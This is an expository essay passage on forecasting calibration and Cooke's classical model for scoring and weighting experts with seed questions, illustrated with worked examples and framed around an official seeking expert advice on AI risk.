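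Discussion may reduce some of the remaining overconfidence. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) used the four-step format with 76 people forecasting events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and starfish numbers. At first, individuals' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time, and so did ranges made by averaging the answers within each of eight groups. Participants then saw their group's answers, exchanged comments by email and answered again. After this, the groups' averaged ranges contained the truth 77% of the time. Nobody answered twice without the discussion, so some of the gain may have come from answering a second time.

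The reef study also suggests that an official who relies on nominations to decide whom to invite could easily miss some of the best-calibrated people. When participants named people they considered experts, they named 85 men and 37 women. But women's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, even though women's ranges were only slightly wider. One study can't establish a general difference between the sexes.

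When experts estimate the chance of an AI disaster before 2035, their answer is itself a probability, so the four-step format would require them to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe a version in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that drops the fourth question and asks only for the lowest, highest and best probability. The bounds are mainly meant to make the expert think harder about the best estimate. Nobody can later check whether such a range was too narrow, because whether or not the disaster happens, the outcome doesn't reveal what the right probability was.

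*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that has people make a series of choices, then builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that asked for estimates directly, and it also produced more accurate best guesses.

Feedback does not reliably correct overconfidence. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore measured how certain people were without asking them. Participants estimated local temperatures, and in some rounds they could win a prize for guessing too high but not for guessing too low. A person who is unsure should guess much higher in such a round. Participants raised their guesses too little given how much they actually knew, even after feedback on their accuracy. According to the Association for Psychological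 Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, the researchers could counteract this overconfidence only by telling participants that their errors were 2.5 times as large as they really were, which an official could hardly do to an advisory panel.

Weather forecasters show that years of daily feedback can reduce overconfidence even though a short session does not. Training also seems to help. Recchia and colleagues point to the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers were very well calibrated in a forecasting tournament that lasted several years. The project also put its forecasters in teams and gave them reasons to be accurate, so it is unclear how much training alone contributed. For a panel that meets twice, the four-step question followed by a discussion is more practical, but the official should expect the ranges to remain somewhat too narrow.

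### Hedging, alarm and reassurance

An adviser can avoid overconfidence by making forecasts too vague to be useful. A forecast that a capability will arrive between next month and 2100 is very likely to be right, but officials cannot plan around it. Physicists who compile official values of constants face a similar choice, which Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls a dilemma of safety versus precision.

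An adviser who gives eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones can appear perfectly calibrated at 80%, so calibration alone won't expose such advice. Hemming and colleagues therefore also scored the reef forecasters on how wide their ranges were compared with the full spread of everyone's answers.

Some experienced forecasters are too cautious. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Mandel and Barnes of more than 3,500 forecasts from intelligence reports, in which the analysts were systematically underconfident, possibly because they answer to superiors who remember mistakes. If events that an analyst gives a 70% chance happen 85% of the time, an official who takes the 70% literally will prepare too little, and automatically discounting the analyst's confidence would make the error worse.

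Vague language causes a different problem, which is that readers can misjudge how confident an adviser is. When an adviser says a disaster "could" happen, one minister may hear 5% and another 60%. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes climate scientists who resisted stating their confidence explicitly, even though readers had taken earlier, imprecise forecasts to be more confident than the scientists intended. An adviser who can't honestly give a number may still have useful advice. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue from the history of measuring the speed of light that investigating uncertainty is valuable even when it doesn't produce a number. For example, an AI safety researcher could list the ways a test might mislead and say which of them the team has ruled out.

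Advisers may also choose a number for the effect it will have. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA officially estimated one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, as Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. The explosion came on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. If the estimate had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 missions would have been about 1 in 4,000. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. NASA already had strong evidence against the figure, according to a 2024 essay in Fast Company. Outsiders can't tell from a number whether the people who gave it believed it, but an agency whose programme depends on public confidence has a motive to prefer a low estimate of risk.

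Recchia and colleagues note that experts who thrive on media attention may gain more from striking predictions than from accurate ones. They also report Tetlock's finding that the political experts who advised policymakers and appeared in the media more often were more overconfident. Confident people may seek out attention, or they may attract it by sounding sure. Either way, the advisers an official hears from most easily are likely to be more overconfident than their colleagues.

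During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% to 150% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" scenarios were too pessimistic. Forecasts that turn out too high aren't proof of deliberate alarm, and some warnings may have helped to prevent the deaths they predicted. Six years later, infectious disease experts' forecasts were mostly too low, so officials can't correct such forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

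Exaggerated alarm also takes longer to expose than exaggerated reassurance. One early explosion was enough to discredit NASA's figure, but an adviser who correctly put the risk of an AI disaster at 10% a year would still have a 35% chance of seeing none in ten years. The official can get earlier evidence by asking what the adviser expects to happen in the meantime. Someone who gives a 50% chance of disaster by 2035 should be able to name events that would be likely by 2028 if that were right, and give a probability for each.

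## Scoring experts with seed questions

An official who needs advice on a licensing bill this year can't wait until 2028 to see whose predictions come true. An analyst can instead build a short track record for each expert now with seed questions, whose answers the analyst can check at once or within weeks. Roger Cooke, at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method. He called it the classical model because it scores experts much as classical statistics tests a hypothesis.

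Official bodies use the method. Colson and Cooke note that the US National Academies recommended it in 2017 for work on the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes a course on the method for the European Food Safety Authority.

### Counting where the truth falls

Each expert answers the seed questions and also the target questions, which are the ones the official needs answered. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who answers 2, 6 and 20 months has divided the possible answers into four intervals: below 2, from 2 to 6, from 6 to 20, and above 20. The expert's own percentiles imply how often the truth should fall in each:

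p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how often the truth actually fell in each interval and divides by the number of seed questions to get the observed shares, s. These will differ from p through bad judgment, bad luck or both. The size of the mismatch is

mismatch = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

where M is the number of seed questions, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the four intervals. An empty interval adds nothing. The mismatch is zero when s equals p and grows as they move apart.

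The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which such an expert's mismatch approximately follows if there are many questions and the answers are unrelated. There are 3 degrees of freedom because any three of the four shares determine the fourth. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

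Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the share of true answers that fell in each interval for three experts who each answered ten seed questions. The table shows these shares as counts out of ten, with the experts named Ana, Ben and Carl.

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
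| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| Carl | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Ana's mismatch is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2), or about 0.89. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time, so there is no reason to doubt her from these answers. Nobody can score higher with ten questions, because matching p exactly would require half a true answer to fall in each outer interval. A perfect score of 1 takes at least 20 questions. Carl's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time.

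The score falls steeply as the evidence against an expert builds up. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads six times in ten. An expert who put the chance of heads at one half would score 0.38, the probability of six or more heads with a fair coin. An expert who put it at one tenth would score about 0.0001.

Most real experts score closer to Carl than to Ana. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, in which 322 experts each answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Only 87 scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

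The calibration score ignores how far an expert's best guesses were from the truth. Seed questions come in different units, such as tonnes, days and percentages, and there is no obvious way to average an error of three tonnes with an error of three days. As a result, a better-calibrated forecast can have less accurate best guesses. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe a study in which five property experts forecast office rents in Dutch cities. A plain average of their distributions was poorly calibrated because only 4 of 16 rents were above its medians. Yet those medians were slightly closer to the actual rents than the medians of a better-calibrated combination.

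### Measuring how much an answer tells

An expert who gives very wide ranges is of little use, so the classical model also has an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one, which treats every value on the scale as equally likely. For one question, the score is

information = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the whole scale that each interval takes up. Suppose the question asks for a percentage, so the scale runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has intervals covering 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale. The outer intervals each contribute 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.4) and the inner ones 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.1), which add up to about 1.15. An expert who answers 10, 50 and 90 gets only about 0.04. Answers of 5, 50 and 95 would score exactly zero because they match the flat distribution. The analyst averages the results over all the seed questions to get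 the expert's information score.

The score depends on how the expert spreads probability within a range as well as on the range's width. Hanea and Nane point out that answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although that range is three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60. The expert has made a very specific claim by putting 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

Many quantities have no natural limits, so the analyst has to construct the scale. The analyst usually takes the smallest range that includes every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. One expert's extreme answer can therefore stretch the scale and make everyone else look more informative, so information scores from different panels aren't comparable.

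### Turning scores into weights

The truth plays almost no part in the information score, so experts can raise theirs just by giving narrower ranges. Cooke's formula prevents this from paying off by multiplying the two scores:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

The symbol ∝ means the analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose Ana's information score is 0.9, Ben's is 1.4 and Carl's is 2.0. The products are 0.83 × 0.9 = 0.75 for Ana, 0.39 × 1.4 = 0.55 for Ben and about 0.004 for Carl. With a cut-off of 0.05, Ana gets about 58% of the weight, Ben about 42% and Carl nothing.

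Carl was the most confident of the three, and he drops out regardless of his seniority or citation count. Even without a cut-off, he would get only 0.3% of the weight. He would need an information score of about 400 to match Ana by giving narrower ranges. The highest score among the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted was 3.81.

For each target question, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. If Ana gives a 10% chance that a downloadable model will take more than a year to match today's best commercial one, and Ben gives 40%, the combined chance is 0.58 × 10% + 0.42 × 40%, or about 23%. In a common variation, the analyst calculates the information score separately for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic has less influence on that question.

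The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying several values, each of which leaves a different group of experts. For each group, the analyst combines the answers to the seed questions and scores the combination as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed in 2008, one person ended up with all the weight.

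An official may find it hard to tell a distinguished adviser that their weight is zero. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight can still be valuable. In their example, a panel on melting ice sheets, only two experts received any weight, but removing a third, whose weight was zero, cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. An unweighted expert can affect the combination because every member's answers help to set the scale.

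The cut-off also encourages experts to answer honestly. Suppose an analyst instead scored experts by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. An expert who thinks three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% would expect an average score of 0.38 for reporting those chances, but 0.5 for claiming to be certain of the most likely one. Cooke proved that his formula with a cut-off gives experts who answer many seed questions the highest expected weight only if they report what they believe. This is a long-run result, and ten questions may be too few for it to apply.

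### Writing good seed questions

The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, so the two sets of questions should be as similar as possible. Cooke and Goossens's 1999 guide classifies seed questions by whether they come from the expert's own subject or an adjacent one, and by whether the answer exists yet. A retrodiction is a question about something that has already happened but whose answer the expert doesn't know. The table gives Hanea and Nane's ratings, with examples for a panel whose target question is how many *Salmonella* infections a Dutch province will have in 2030.

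| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Own subject | Most desirable: the province's *Salmonella* infections next month | Reasonable: *Salmonella* infections in a past outbreak there, from a confidential report |
| Adjacent subject | Reasonable: next month's infections with another bacterium | Last resort: past infections with that other bacterium |

A study of the North American Great Lakes used seed questions that closely resembled its main questions. Officials wanted to know how much damage invasive species had done after arriving on ocean-going ships. The experts had to estimate what fish catches, days of sport fishing and similar quantities would have been if those ships had never come, which nobody can observe. As seed questions, the researchers asked for the actual figures for 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. Nine well-qualified experts answered 13 of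 these questions. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight.

When a problem is too new for seed questions about it, an analyst can ask about closely related problems instead. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on a parasite in a species of oyster for which no data existed. The analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster.

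Experts must know something relevant to the answer to a seed question. In a study of space debris, analysts asked how many pieces entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count those seed questions as a failure.

General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work either. In an experiment that Cooke and Goossens describe in their guide, teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, but no better on general knowledge. The experiment also suggests that experience helps, though comparing teachers with students provides little evidence about whether people with twenty years in a field do better than those with five.

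A seed question should also have the same format as the target question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. A seed question should test judgment rather than memory by making experts weigh several sources of uncertainty, as the target question does. Colson and Cooke suggest looking for answers in forthcoming reports, unpublished data, or new analyses of subgroups within existing data.

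All the experts should answer the same seed questions. A study of Dutch project managers found that the younger ones were better at judging the chances of project proposals. But a larger share of their projects were in the Netherlands, where projects were more predictable than those abroad, so their questions may have been easier.

If experts could look up the answers, a facilitator should sit with them while they work, ideally one who doesn't know the answers and so can't give them away. Hanea and Nane also recommend getting one or two specialists to help write the questions. Those specialists can't serve on the panel, which is a drawback in a field with few people to choose from.

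Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, however many target questions there were. Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, though they say this comes from experience, not research on fatigue. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) reports that 21 of 49 studies used exactly ten, fewer than Hanea and Nane advise. Experts tire after about two hours, according to Cooke and Goossens, and a full study takes an analyst one to three months of work.

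An analyst who can't find relevant seed questions could use questions about other subjects. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021) tested this in *What is a Good Calibration Question?* and found that experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different subjects. But weights based on irrelevant questions did about as well as weights based on relevant ones, which suggests that relevance may matter less than Cooke's approach assumes. The researchers still advise weighting experts equally when no relevant questions are available, so an official would need questions about AI to score AI safety researchers.

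### Why small differences mean little

With ten questions, one answer can greatly change an expert's score. If one of the four true values between Ana's 5th and 50th percentiles had been just below the 5th instead, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

The gap between Ana and Ben could be equally accidental. In Hanea and Nane's original example, the experts with these two scores gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles on every question. They differed on only four medians, and the lower-scoring expert got all four exactly right. Because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, those exact answers cut the expert's score by more than half.

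Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should treat any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good calibration and not read much into differences above it. But Cooke's weights depend on those differences. If Ana and Ben counted as equally well calibrated, their weights would depend only on their information scores, and Ben would get 61% of the weight instead of 42%. The official can be fairly confident about excluding Carl, but has little reason to favour Ana over Ben.

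Passing the threshold is weak evidence of good calibration. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four times out of ten, twice at each end, still scores 0.10. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would miss that often only about 1% of the time. The calibration score is higher than that partly because it also depends on how evenly the true values fall on either side of the median, where this expert does well. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane compared it with simulated results and found a clear mismatch at ten questions but a good fit at 100, far more than any panel could answer.

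Related questions cause errors in the other direction. If every seed question is about the same year or the same industry, an expert's one mistake can look like ten. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated well-calibrated experts answering related questions and found that a test that should have failed 5% of them failed up to 68%. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

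Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. In Calleo's model, if the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to no more than about 15 unrelated ones. Some of the very low scores in published studies may therefore exaggerate how badly the experts did. A shared surprise is less likely to explain Carl's misses, since three true values were below his ranges and three were above. An analyst can reduce the problem by drawing questions from several sources and periods.

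### What Cooke's four principles require

Experts will still disagree after the scoring, and the official has to defend whatever number comes out. Cooke proposed four principles that any scientific method of combining expert judgments should meet:

1. Scrutability: reviewers can see all the data and tools and reproduce the result.
2. Empirical control: the analyst checks experts' numbers against reality.
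3. Neutrality: the method encourages experts to say what they really think and doesn't bias the result.
4. Fairness: nobody judges the experts before the analyst has processed their answers.

Seed questions provide the empirical control, and a scoring formula that rewards honest answers serves neutrality. Fairness rules out giving a professor extra weight in advance, but seniority can still affect who gets invited. Cooke and Goossens's own guide lists reputation, publications and awards among the criteria for choosing a panel. Applying those criteria strictly in a young field could exclude good forecasters before anyone had tested them.

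Scrutability can conflict with honesty, because experts may not want their employers to see their answers. Cooke and Goossens recommend publishing the experts' names separately from their answers, which appear under labels such as "expert 3", and letting only qualified reviewers see who gave which answer. A researcher at an AI company could then give a higher probability of disaster than the company would like without being quoted by name in the press.

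Officials sometimes predict that experts will refuse to be scored. Cooke and Goossens say that experts have overwhelmingly supported the idea, though people who dislike it may have declined to take part.

The principles matter most if everyone accepts them before seeing the results. Cooke and Goossens ask the experts and the officials to commit to the method in advance. Anyone who later rejects the answer has to show that the method broke a requirement of good science. For the licensing bill, the official would have to publish the seed questions' sources, the scoring formula and the rule for choosing the cut-off before any expert answered. Otherwise, a company that disliked the result could reasonably suspect that the official had chosen the rules to get that result.

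## Does weighting experts by their scores work?

Announcing the scoring rules in advance makes the result easier to defend, but it doesn't make it accurate. Performance weighting bases each expert's weight on their scores on seed questions, so it helps only if the experts who do well on those questions also do better on the target questions. Equal weighting counts every expert's distribution the same and needs no seed questions. The official therefore needs to know whether performance weighting gives better answers than equal weighting, and whether the improvement justifies one to three months of an analyst's time.

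### Testing the weights on other questions

The most direct test would be to wait for the answers to the target questions and see which combination came closer. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) points out that this is rarely possible, because people ask for expert judgment when they can't observe the answer. Researchers have to test the method on the seed questions instead.

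An in-sample comparison uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results. The score is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in-sample in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. This is weak evidence because the analyst chose the weights and the cut-off to suit those questions. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weighting scored 1.7 times as high as equal weighting in-sample, but less than half as high on questions not used to set the weights.

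Cross-validation avoids this problem by holding some questions back. With ten seed questions, it works like this:

1. The analyst sets two questions aside.
2. The analyst scores the experts on the other eight and works out their weights.
3. The analyst combines the experts' answers to the two questions held back, once with these weights and once with equal weights, and scores both combinations.
4. The analyst repeats this for all 45 possible pairs and averages the scores.

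On this test, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. The result depends on how many questions the analyst uses to set the weights, as the table shows.

| Share of seed questions used to set weights | Studies in which performance weighting did better | Chance of at least this many if the methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 of 33 | 4% |
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 24% |
| 40% | 20 of 33 | 15% |
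| 60% | 24 of 33 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 0.2% |

Colson and Cooke prefer 80% mainly because the weights are then fairly stable and resemble those from the full set of questions. That is a sensible reason, but performance weighting also won at least as often at 80% as at any other share they tried. When they averaged over all the shares, performance weighting did better in 23 studies, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

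*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the 80% test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them. If the methods were equally good and the studies were independent, the chance of that would be about one in five million. The studies aren't fully independent, since six of them belong to one evaluation of programmes to enrol American children in health insurance, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the result.

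As in the first 33 studies, only about a quarter of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to the 2020 paper, gives the count as 140 of 530. An earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), gives 133 of 516.

### Where the gain comes from

Performance weighting beat equal weighting because its answers were more concentrated, which made up for a lower calibration score. Its calibration score on the held-back questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average. In the first 33 studies, performance weighting's information score, which measures concentration, was about twice as high. Cooke and colleagues say this corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range.

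Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. If the official has to choose a date for new safeguards, a range of 4 to 13 months is more useful than one of 2 to 20, provided the truth falls inside it. The average over 49 studies suggests that the loss of calibration is small, but an analyst can hardly measure that loss in a single study, where each test uses only two or three questions. Ranges labeled 90% that contain the truth only 70% of the time will still contain both answers in a two-question test 49% of the time, compared with 81% for correctly labeled ranges.

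Weighting adds less to the accuracy of best guesses. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single number from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination. Giving the experts' full distributions equal weight and taking the median of the result produced errors only about 1.13 times as large. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions, which an official can do without scoring anybody. The comparison was in-sample, so the remaining 13% difference may overstate the benefit of performance weighting.

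### Whether good and bad scores are just luck

In any panel, some people will score better than others by chance. If luck explained all the differences, an expert's score on the seed questions would not predict the accuracy of their answers to the target questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers among experts.

On the panel of Ana, Ben and Carl, Carl's 90% ranges missed the truth on six of the ten seed questions, while Ana's and Ben's missed on two each. For each question, an analyst randomly assigns the three real answers to three imaginary experts. Each imaginary expert gets a mixture of answers and misses about 3.3 questions on average. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times. If the shuffled panels rarely contain anyone with a record as bad as Carl's, his misses probably reflect something about him.

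Cooke and colleagues ran 1,000 shuffles for each of the 49 panels and compared several statistics, including the panel's average calibration score. If the differences between experts were only luck, two or three of the panels should have a higher average than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck alone could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

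The shuffled panels reproduced the very low scores less well than the very high ones, which strengthens the case for excluding people like Carl.

Cooke and colleagues also argue that the result refutes the claim that equal weighting is as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill while ten questions measure the difference too poorly for the weights to help. The test may also detect a habit rather than knowledge, since someone who always gives narrow ranges will miss often on any subject. That would fit Hemming, Hanea and Burgman's finding that weights based on irrelevant questions did about as well as weights based on relevant ones. Detecting the habit is still useful, because an expert with this habit will probably give narrow ranges on the target questions too.

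### The critics and Cooke's replies

Cooke's critics have often used his own data. He and Goossens published the results of 45 studies completed by 2006, known as the TU Delft database, so that other researchers could test the method. The studies ranged from 4 to 77 experts and from 5 to 55 seed questions.

Robert Clemen was the first to ask how well performance weighting did on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise on more of the database and found a significant advantage for performance weighting with 28 studies, but none with 40.

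Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to his method. Colson and Cooke explain why with two people who forecast coin tosses. The first always gives heads an 80% chance and the second always gives it 20%. An analyst weights each of them by how probable their forecasts made the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weights, so the combined forecast for heads is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The first person's forecasts fit the remaining nine tosses four times as well, and their weight rises to 80%. The combined chance of tails falls to

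0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

and the analyst then scores this forecast against the tail that was removed. Removing a head does the same damage in the other direction. Over all ten tosses, the combination looks about 100 times worse than it would have with equal weights, because (0.32/0.5)¹⁰ is about 0.01.

The example shows that the test can mislead, but it relies on an exactly even split. Averaged over many random runs of ten tosses, the test accurately measures how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. The example therefore can't show how much Clemen's result understates the method's performance in real panels. Colson and Cooke also object that removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, but that is a reason to distrust the weights as well as the test.

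Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so difficult to build a reliable and valid measure of how much someone knows about a subject. Cooke (2015) objected, in a reply with the same title, that they had ignored the large body of public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence would settle whether weighting is useful.

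Cooke's data show that weights have usually helped on held-back seed questions, whatever the weights measure. But those questions are similar to the other seed questions by design. If the target questions are of a different kind, the weights could fail on them without cross-validation showing a problem. A convincing experiment would fix the weights in advance, wait for the answers to real target questions, and compare the two methods on those.

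Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people with a stake in the method. Cooke co-wrote both large cross-validation studies. A third, by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, found that performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies, but Mazzuchi is also one of Cooke's co-authors. The data are public, so anyone can check the results, though Colson and Cooke report that several teams' software gave different results from the standard program. They count only Eggstaff's code, corrected after publication, as fully verified. Some more sceptical researchers have reached similar conclusions. Wilson and Farrow questioned whether experts' performance persists, but Cooke and colleagues report that Wilson and Farrow also found equal weighting inferior in the older studies.

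A team that normally weights experts equally found a smaller benefit. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's formula to the final answers from the Great Barrier Reef study, in which 58 people in eight groups answered 13 questions. The median group's calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and Cooke's usual weights. Performance weighting narrowed the ranges by about a tenth of the spread of everyone's answers, but in some groups the weighted best guesses were less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues conclude that improvement is not guaranteed. They tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which should have favoured performance weighting, so the benefit on new questions could be even smaller.

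### Small panels and unstable weights

Having few experts to invite doesn't by itself rule out performance weighting in a young field. Of the 49 panels, 32 had ten members or fewer, and Colson and Cooke found no significant link between a panel's size and the success of performance weighting. The calibration of the best expert mattered most. On the questions held back, performance weighting scored on average 1.54 times as high as equal weighting in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 times as high in the others.

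Small panels are more likely to lack such an expert. If about 26% of experts score above 0.05, as in the 49 studies, a random panel of five has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and a panel of ten has about a 5% chance. Equal weighting can still do fairly well in this situation, because experts who are wrong in different directions produce a wide combined range. In a study of underground gas pipes, the top-ranked of 11 experts had a calibration score close to zero, but the equally weighted combination scored 0.23. Equal weighting also did better on the questions held back.

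A shortage of seed questions is harder to overcome. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with only 20% or 40% of the questions, performance weighting had no significant advantage. Weights based on so few answers mostly reflect luck. Even with ten questions, one more miss would cut Ana's share of the weight from 58% to about 34%.

More questions don't always fix this. A 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, more of both than most panels. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them got anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

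Unstable weights matter little if the leading experts agree, because the official will get a similar answer whoever gets the most weight. But if one leading expert puts the chance of an AI disaster before 2035 at 2% and another puts it at 50%, the official's answer will depend on the choice of seed questions. A company or campaign group that dislikes the answer could fairly object on those grounds.

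Equal weighting is the safer choice in that case, and also when the analyst can't find about ten relevant seed questions or nobody on the panel scores above 0.05. An official who mainly wants to avoid being surprised has less use for the narrower ranges that performance weighting provides. Colson and Cooke themselves suggest that equal weights may be preferable if performance weighting does better in-sample but worse in cross-validation. The official can write such a rule into the plan before anyone answers, along with a limit on how far a weight may move when the analyst drops a question.

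Another option is to exclude only the experts with extremely low scores and weight the rest equally. Those scores are the hardest to explain by luck, and this option doesn't depend on small differences between people like Ana and Ben. Colson and Cooke's comparison didn't include it, so the case for it is indirect.

Choosing people by their track records clearly can work when there is enough data. Colson and Cooke point to the Good Judgment Project, which selected a small group of "superforecasters" for their accuracy on earlier questions and in effect gave the other 98% of participants no weight. But the project had thousands of forecasters to choose from, and a panel of ten AI safety researchers is too small to select the top 2%.

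### Substitutes for a track record

The validation studies also tested only ranges for quantities, such as tonnes or months, and not probabilities of events, which limits their use to an official worried about disasters. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, explain that scoring event probabilities reliably takes many more seed questions. If an expert gives a range of 4 to 8 months and the answer turns out to be 20, that one outcome is good evidence that the range was poor, but a single outcome is very little evidence about the quality of a 15% forecast.

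Hanea and colleagues therefore looked for signs of good judgment that an analyst could use as weights without seed questions. They compared 21 ways of combining forecasts. Their most detailed data came from a 2019 workshop in the Netherlands, where participants estimated the chances that 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Most participants were postgraduates or early-career researchers. The table shows how well four of these weights performed at the workshop.

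| Basis for the weight | How the researchers measured it | Result compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Number and variety of reasons given | Poor Brier scores, average on other measures |
| Willingness to revise | Change in estimates after discussion | Best at ranking true claims above false ones, among the worst on other measures |
| Relevant knowledge | Optional quiz on statistics and research methods | Too little benefit to clearly justify the extra work |
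| Confidence | Narrowness of the range around the probability | Fairly good Brier scores |

All 21 methods scored similarly at the workshop, with Brier scores from 0.11 to 0.15, and Hanea and colleagues don't consider any of the differences significant. Most methods beat a simple average of the probabilities, but the most consistently successful method gave everyone equal weight and then moved the average towards 0 or 1. Hanea and colleagues say it isn't clear that weighting by these substitutes is worthwhile.

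The poor result for reasoning may be because participants discussed the findings face to face and didn't bother to type all their reasons into the computer. Counting reasons is also a crude measure of their quality, because a person can list five bad ones. An official could try to judge the quality of the reasons directly, but would face Goldman's problem that a layperson can't tell which of an expert's premises are true.

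Willingness to revise seems worth having, since Tetlock's foxes changed their minds more readily than hedgehogs and forecast better. But weighting experts by it also rewards someone who abandons a correct estimate to agree with a mistaken group. Experts who knew the rule could earn extra weight by giving a false first answer and then "revising" it to what they already believed.

The official should still ask researchers for their reasons, even without using them to set weights, because the reasons can show whether researchers who agree reached their views independently.

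## Combining judgments in a small field

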